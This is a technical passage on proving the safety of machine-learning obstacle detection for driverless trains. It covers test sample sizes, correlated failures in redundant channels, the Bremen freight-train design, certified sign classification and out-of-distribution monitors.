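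Next, they suppose that there is one more class of obstacles, which the network does not recognise, and keep drawing images until one from that class would almost certainly have appeared. If this class makes up 1% of obstacles, it appears with 95% probability after 299 draws, as in the zero-failure rule. The method therefore needs at least as many draws as that rule to support the same claim. Its benefit is evidence that the test has covered everything the network treats as an obstacle. Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023), in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, consider such knowledge of the network's interior essential for trusting the statistics. The draws must still come from a large and representative collection of obstacle images, which railways do not have.

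Engineering knowledge can reduce the testing further. If the supplier can show that a detector which finds a person at 610 metres never loses them at shorter distances, it can test one distance band instead of five and needs a fifth of the encounters. But the shunting locomotive missed the largest cubes, so nearer objects, which look bigger, may not be easier to detect. The supplier should continue some test runs to short range to check.

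Earlier encounters can also count towards the total, but with less weight. If the same network, with the same cameras, has already completed 600 clean encounters on another line, the assessor might count each as a fraction of a new one.

| Weight of each earlier encounter | Credit | New encounters needed for 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 299 |
| 10% | 60 | 239 |
| 25% | 150 | 149 |
| 50% | 300 | 0 |

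The result depends on how much weight the old encounters get, and there is no formula for choosing that weight. The supplier and the assessor should agree on it before the new tests begin, based on how similar the two lines are in each slice. A weight of 50% would mean the supplier did not have to test on the new line at all, which is hard to defend. If the network has been retrained, the old encounters should get no weight.

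General evidence about the supplier can be expressed as prior odds. Suppose, as in the comparison of the two certified suppliers, that a detector misses either 0.2% or 3% of obstacles and that both kinds are equally common. Each obstacle it detects then multiplies the odds that it is the better kind by 0.998 / 0.97, or about 1.029. Reaching 95% probability takes 104 detections without a miss. If a certificate doubles the prior odds, 80 are enough.

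In this example, the certificate reduces the number of test encounters needed by 24, but the assumption that there are only two kinds of detector reduces it by far more. A detector that misses 1.1% of obstacles, just outside the target, would complete 104 encounters without a miss about 32% of the time. Unless the supplier has data to rule out such detectors, the assessor should require all 299 encounters.

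## Using redundancy and runtime monitors when the model's evidence is too weak

If tests can show only that the network misses at most 1% of obstacles, and the railway needs at most 0.1%, the designers can add equipment that catches some of the network's misses. Thomas and Conrad list the main options: a conventional program beside the network, several dissimilar networks whose results a voter combines, plausibility checks against maps and position data, and monitors that flag unfamiliar inputs while the train is running. Each option helps only when it catches an obstacle that the network misses. Showing how often both miss the same obstacle can take as much testing as the designers hoped to save.

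### What a second channel is worth

A channel is a sensor together with the software that interprets its data. Suppose the regional train has two channels and brakes if either reports an obstacle. If each misses 1% of obstacles and their misses are independent, both miss the same obstacle in

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01% of encounters.

Now suppose that a tenth of each channel's misses have a cause that affects both, such as the sun shining straight into the lenses. These shared misses occur in 0.1% of encounters. The other 0.9% coincide only by chance, so the joint figure is

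0.001 + 0.009² ≈ 0.0011, or 0.11%.

The second channel reduces the misses by a factor of nine instead of a hundred. Further training that halved the unshared misses would barely help, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from misses that both channels share.

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, express this as an approximate formula for two channels that each fail with probability *p*,

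joint miss probability ≈ *ρp* + *p*²,

where *ρ* is the correlation between their failures, from 0 (independent) to 1 (always together). The table applies it to two channels that each miss 1%, with one encounter per 10,000 hours.

| Correlation | Joint miss probability | Missed obstacles per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.01 | 0.02% | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.6 | 0.6% | 6 × 10⁻⁷ |
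| 1 | 1% | 10⁻⁶ |

Channels can be correlated even if nothing ever blinds both at once. Suppose that 5% of encounters happen in low sun, where each channel misses 15% of obstacles, and that each misses 0.26% in other light. Each channel then misses 1% overall. Even if their misses are completely independent within each kind of light, the joint figure is

0.05 × 0.15² + 0.95 × 0.0026² ≈ 0.0011,

which is again 0.11%. Bad light makes both channels worse at the same time, and that is enough.

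### Evidence of independence

Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters and everyday objects. When both networks learned from the same images, the correlation between their errors was 0.71 for letters and about 0.74 for objects. Training them on separate images reduced it to 0.58 and about 0.65. Giving the networks different structures or different starting values made hardly any difference. In a further experiment, they used views of three-dimensional digits from different directions to simulate different sensors. This lowered the correlation more, but not to the level that independence requires.

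These are toy problems, and Gottschalk and colleagues warn that the results do not carry over directly to cameras, lidar and radar. But the results are a good reason not to assume that two networks are independent just because different teams trained them. A supplier has to look for each shared cause separately.

| What the channels share | How both could miss the same person | Evidence that would count |
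|---|---|---|
| Weather and light | Low sun dazzles both cameras | Joint misses counted separately in low sun, at dusk and in drizzle |
| Training data | Neither network has learned from people in dark clothes | Recordings of different people in different places, and a test on encounters from a third source |
| Labels | Both teams follow a guideline that treats a seated person as luggage | Separate guidelines and labellers, and staged trials in which the testers know where the person is |

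Physical differences between sensors can support part of the argument that they won't fail together. A lidar provides its own light, so darkness that disables an ordinary camera won't disable the lidar. Fog and a dirty window can still affect both.

The most convincing evidence is a count of how often one channel works when the other fails. If the camera network misses 29 representative obstacles and the lidar channel reports all of them, the supplier can claim with 95% confidence that the lidar misses at most a tenth of what the camera misses. But a network that misses 1% of obstacles needs about 2,900 encounters to produce 29 misses. Testing the two channels together to show a joint miss probability of at most 0.1% takes 2,995 encounters, so counting the camera's misses saves almost no testing. Gottschalk and colleagues also conclude, from a different calculation, that proving the correlation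 is low enough requires about as much data as testing the whole system directly.

### A conventional checker beside the network

A conventional checker avoids two of the shared causes because it has no training data and no labels. It might use lidar to look for anything that rises above the rails in the train's path. Programmers write its rules, so an assessor can trace them to requirements in the usual way.

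How much this helps depends on which part has to meet the target. If the checker meets it alone, the safety case doesn't have to rely on the network, which can only add alarms. The designers could then keep the network at Basic Integrity, provided it cannot suppress or delay the checker's alarms. If the checker also misses too many obstacles, the safety case has to rely on both parts, and the supplier must again count the obstacles that both miss.

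Conventional software is not always a better detector. According to *RailVQA* (2026), early programs that compared images or analysed apparent motion often had high false-alarm rates. The automated locomotive in a simulated Munich yard missed the largest cubes because of the settings of a conventional grouping program. But an assessor could find and understand that fault, which is the main advantage of a conventional checker.

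### The Bremen design for a freight train

In 2023 Gleirscher and colleagues, in a group led from the University of Bremen, calculated what redundancy could achieve for a driverless freight train. They set the tolerable hazard rate at 10⁻⁷ per hour, at the boundary of SIL 3, arguing that a freight train endangers fewer people than a passenger train. The revised report by Peleska and colleagues adds that trains carrying dangerous goods may need a driver on board.

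The detector consists of three modules with two channels each. In each module, one channel uses a neural network and the other preferably uses conventional image processing. The module's voter reports an obstacle if either channel does, and if their distances differ, it passes on the shorter one. If the channels keep disagreeing, it also reports a fault. A further voter lets the train proceed only if all three modules report a clear track, which is why the design is called three-out-of-three. An obstacle therefore goes unreported only if all six channels miss it or a voter fails.

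1. Analysts draw a fault tree for one module. They start from the hazard, a report of "no obstacle" when there is one, and work back to its causes. Either the channels contradict each other and the voter handles this wrongly, or both channels fail together.
2. Testers estimate how often each channel misclassifies an obstacle.
3. Testers check whether the two channels are independent.
4. Analysts model the module as a Markov chain, a set of states with a rate for each transition, covering sensing, interpretation, communication and voting. Software then calculates the probability of an unreported obstacle as a function of the two channels' error probabilities.
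5. Analysts combine three modules and compare the hazard rate with the target.

Step 2 uses the test in which obstacle images are drawn at random until every class that the network recognises has appeared. If the classes have probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₗ, the expected number of draws is

∫₀^∞ [1 − (1 − e^(−*p*₁*x*)) × … × (1 − e^(−*p*ₗ*x*))] d*x*.

If three classes make up 60%, 30% and 10% of obstacles, it takes about 11 random draws on average to see every class at least once. With an additional hidden class of 1% that the network does not recognise, it takes about 101. Peleska and colleagues add the possible share of the hidden class to the measured miss probability as a safety margin. If many images fit no known class, the developers retrain the network with more data and restart the test. For the conventional channel, a class consists of all images that take the same path through the program.

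For the calculation, the group assumed that each channel misses 4% of obstacles, and that an obstacle or degraded sensor data occurs twice in 24 hours:

- one module misses 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016
- three modules miss 0.0016³ ≈ 4.1 × 10⁻⁹
- the hazard rate is 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ × 2/24 ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour.

This is almost 300 times better than the target. The first version of the paper gave about 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour for a single module, which does not follow from the paper's inputs. The revised report corrects the figure to 1.3 × 10⁻⁴, which does not change the final result.

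### How much the result depends on independence

A miss probability of 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ means the six channels together would miss one obstacle in 244 million. Even a very few shared misses would make the actual rate much higher.

| Share of a channel's misses common to all six | Hazard rate per hour |
|---|---|
| None | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 1 in 33,000 | 10⁻⁷ |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 in 10 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ |

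The requirement is so strict partly because the group's encounter rate is about 800 times the rate assumed for the regional train. At one encounter per 10,000 hours, the six channels could share one miss in 40 and still meet the target. That limit is less strict, but nobody has shown that cameras looking at the same scene can meet it.

The independence test in step 3 compares the pixels the two channels rely on instead of counting joint misses. For each test image, an explanation method finds the pixels that were essential to each channel's answer. A chi-square test, a standard check for association, then compares the two sets over the whole series of images. If it indicates dependence, the developers retrain the network on different data or change its structure. In Peleska and colleagues' example, one channel recognises a car on the track by its wheels and the other by its radiator grille.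 They conclude that two such channels also make their errors independently.

That conclusion is the weakest part of the analysis. Two channels can rely on different parts of a car in good light and both fail when glare hides the whole car. A person 610 metres away covers so few pixels that the channels can hardly rely on different parts of the person. The test may help find channels that are too similar, but passing it does not justify multiplying six probabilities.

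The calculation also assumes that the developers build all the hardware and conventional software to SIL 4, and that at least one channel in a module detects when fog or snow has made its images useless. Both are more plausible than the assumption of independence. A conventional program can detect fog by checking whether successive images are identical and have no discernible shapes.

Peleska and colleagues acknowledge that the railway standards alone do not support the argument. They read the edition of EN 50129 then in force as allowing redundancy to achieve fail-safety only against random hardware faults. Missing a person in a grey coat is a systematic failure, so on that reading designers cannot use a second channel to claim fail-safety against it.

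### UL 4600 and ISO 21448 for perception only

The group therefore proposed adding two standards from outside the railway industry. ANSI/UL 4600 is an American standard for assessing autonomous products of any kind. ISO 21448, written for road vehicles, deals with hazards that arise when equipment works as designed but the design is inadequate for the situation. Both allow a safety case to count a trained network's remaining errors.

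In 2022, Haxthausen and colleagues proposed confining machine learning to the modules that perceive the surroundings, which are then the only safety-critical parts that need UL 4600. The software that decides when to brake remains conventional, and the developer certifies it under the European railway standards. This software also switches between four modes: normal driving, degraded driving at lower speed, remote control, and manual control by a driver who boards the train. An assessor would then have to apply an unfamiliar standard to only a small part of the train. This division is sensible, and a supplier can adopt it whether or not the calculated hazard rate is credible.

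In an evaluation under UL 4600, the developer first identifies the hazards that come from removing the driver, then works out what they mean for the operational design domain (ODD), and then shows how each stage from sensing to braking controls them. Haxthausen and colleagues, who call their study a thought experiment, concluded that freight trains, metros and trams could pass but high-speed passenger trains could not.

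The limit is 120 km/h because the group knew of no reliable failure probabilities for camera-based detectors on faster trains. This does not mean that detectors are good enough up to that speed. With the regional train's brakes and reaction time, stopping from 120 km/h takes about 860 metres, and a heavy freight train would usually need more.

Thomas and Conrad wrote in 2025 that railways still lacked comprehensive guidance on how to argue that learned components are safe. They point to ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 road-vehicle specification, for generic advice on architectures. In aviation, *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) proposes using safety nets to certify neural networks.

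The data have improved somewhat. In 2023 the Bremen group knew of no public database of railway obstacle images and tested its class-finding method on handwritten digits. *Railway Artificial Intelligence Learning Benchmark (RAIL-BENCH)* (2026) provides the first benchmark suite for railway perception, with object detection among its five tasks. A benchmark makes it easier to compare channels on the same images, but step 2 also requires a random sample of the obstacles that trains meet in operation.

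### More channels, more false stops

If a train brakes whenever any channel raises an alarm, it also brakes for every false alarm. The table assumes that each channel misses 1% of obstacles and would cause one needless stop per 1,000 hours, and that all errors are independent.

| Rule | Obstacles missed | Needless stops per 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1% | 1 |
| Two channels, brake if either reports | 0.01% | 2 |
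| Two channels, brake only if both report | 2% | Close to 0 |
| Three channels, brake if any two report | 0.03% | Close to 0 |
| Six channels, brake if any reports | Practically none | 6 |

With six channels, the operator's ten trains would make 240 needless stops a year, but the operator will tolerate only 40. The supplier could raise the detection thresholds until each channel caused only one needless stop per 6,000 hours, but each channel would then miss more obstacles.

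Peleska and colleagues want to let the train proceed when two of the three modules report a clear track, so that one module's false alarm no longer stops it. On their assumptions, each channel could then miss at most about 2.5% of obstacles, instead of 4%. They treat false alarms only as an availability problem, which understates the danger because emergency braking has risks of its own. Their design does reduce the effect of false alarms, though. If the reported obstacle is still far away, the train slows with the service brake and speeds up again once the track is clear. It uses the emergency brake only if the service brake would not stop it in time.

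### Checks against maps and position

A digital map, like the one in AutomatedTrain, can remove false alarms caused by people on platforms or trains on the next line. Haxthausen and colleagues consider it necessary to link perception to a map, but they note that railways do not always know precisely where their tracks lie. Maps also go out of date as vegetation grows and noise barriers appear.

A check that cancels alarms needs much stronger evidence than one that adds caution. If the map places a curve two metres too far to the left, the software may decide that a person on the rails is standing safely beside them. Map errors then become a new cause of missed obstacles in every channel that uses the map, so the supplier should include them in the count of joint misses.

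A map can also help show when the detector is performing poorly. Suppose the line has a mast or signal every 500 metres. At 100 km/h the train passes one every 18 seconds, and the software can check whether the camera detected it at the expected distance. If the camera detects several in a row late, the train slows down. This is a simple test for a dirty window or unexpected mist. It cannot show that the network would detect a person, who is smaller than a mast and may be wearing dark clothes.

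### Certificates for train signs

In *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification*, Roßbach and Leuschel (2023) tested a different kind of checker. The network must output evidence for its answer in a form that a simple program can verify. They call this evidence a certificate, but it is unrelated to robustness certificates or ISO audits. Only the program, not the network, needs formal verification.

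They tried this on three shunting signs, one meaning stop and two permitting movement. Each sign has two similar shapes, and the signs differ only in the angle of those shapes. The certificate contains the camera image, the network's classification and the box around the sign. The checker crops the image to the box, converts it to greyscale and traces the outlines. It accepts the certificate if two separate outlines have similar areas and similar angles, and if the angle matches the classification: 0 degrees for stop, and 45 or 90 degrees for the others.

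The test used 28,283 artificial images with 43,638 signs, made by pasting altered pictures of signs into photographs from train journeys.

| Network | False detections, without and with checker | Correct detections, without and with checker | Share of signs found, without and with checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 4,597 → 2 | 25,514 → 21,714 | 58% → 50% |
| Small | 3,545 → 3 | 26,790 → 22,831 | 61% → 52% |
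| Medium | 5,944 → 0 | 22,728 → 20,460 | 52% → 47% |

The checker removed almost every false detection, but it also rejected 10 to 15% of the correct ones. It takes only about 0.7 milliseconds per certificate. This is a good result for a sign that permits movement, because a false "go" is dangerous and a missed one only delays the train. For a stop sign, a missed detection is the dangerous error, so the checker adds risk when it rejects correct detections. Roßbach and Leuschel also had not yet verified the checker itself, and results on pasted signs may not hold on a real line.

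The method cannot catch an obstacle that the network misses, because there is then no certificate to check. A version for the regional train would instead have to let the train proceed only with a certificate that the track is clear. The evidence might be lidar measurements that follow both rails without interruption for 610 metres. It is doubtful whether a lidar returns enough measurements at that distance, but the idea is promising for slow trains. Roßbach and Leuschel planned to examine obstacle detection next, with lidar and radar among the sensors. *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (2024) combines certificate checking with formal models and with shields, which are programs that block unsafe actions.

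### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution monitor estimates how much an image differs from the training images. A common design measures the distance between the numbers that a late layer of the network produces for the new image and those it produces for the training set, and slows the train if that distance exceeds a threshold. At 40 km/h the regional train can stop within about 110 metres, so the network only has to recognise a person at less than a fifth of the usual distance. If the monitor slows the train from 100 to 40 km/h on 2% of its route, the journey takes about 3% longer, plus the time lost in braking and accelerating. An operator can accept such false alarms far more readily than emergency stops.

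To take credit for the monitor, the supplier has to show that it responds to the images on which the network fails. If the network misses 1% of obstacles and the monitor flags a share *r* of those cases in time to prevent a collision, the system misses

1% × (1 − *r*).

A target of 0.1% requires *r* to be at least 90%. Demonstrating this takes 29 representative misses, all flagged, and therefore about 2,900 encounters. A second channel would need the same number, because the monitor is statistically a second channel. The monitor has usually learned from the same images as the network, so it has the same gaps and needs the same evidence about data and thresholds. For misses inside the ODD, using a learned monitor means proving the monitor's performance instead of the network's, which takes no less evidence.

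Such a monitor is also likely to miss some of the worst errors. Gottschalk and colleagues sorted their test images into eight groups by how uncertain the two networks were. In the most uncertain group, the correlation between the networks' errors was between 0.23 and 0.45. In the most confident group it was close to 1, so when one network was confidently wrong, the other nearly always was too. Neither a monitor based on uncertainty nor a second network would catch these errors. A person in a grey coat in front of a concrete wall might be such a case, because nothing about the image looks unfamiliar.

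The burden is smaller for conditions that engineers can name and measure. A conventional instrument can measure fog, darkness or dirt on the window, and testers can check the instrument without staging encounters with obstacles. They can also set its threshold well inside the limits of the ODD. If the network misses 30% of people in fog, about 100 staged encounters in fog will produce the 29 misses needed to test whether the monitor catches them. The result supports a claim only about fog and doesn't cover other causes of misses, such as grey coats.

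### Testing the combination as one system

For the regional train, a reasonable design has a camera network and a conventional lidar checker, either of which can brake the train, and instruments that slow it at the edge of the ODD. The supplier should stage encounters with the complete train and count the obstacles that the whole system fails to report in time, rather than multiply the miss probabilities of the two channels. The count includes misses from any shared cause that occurs in the test, even if nobody has identified that cause.

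The second channel is still worth adding because it makes the test easier to pass. A single channel that misses exactly 1% of obstacles has only a 5% chance of completing 299 encounters without a miss. Two such channels that share a tenth of their misses have a 72% chance. After a pass, the supplier can still only claim a miss rate of at most 1%, although the train is probably much safer than that. To claim 0.1%, the supplier needs 2,995 encounters without a miss, or evidence about shared failures that nobody has yet published for a railway detector.
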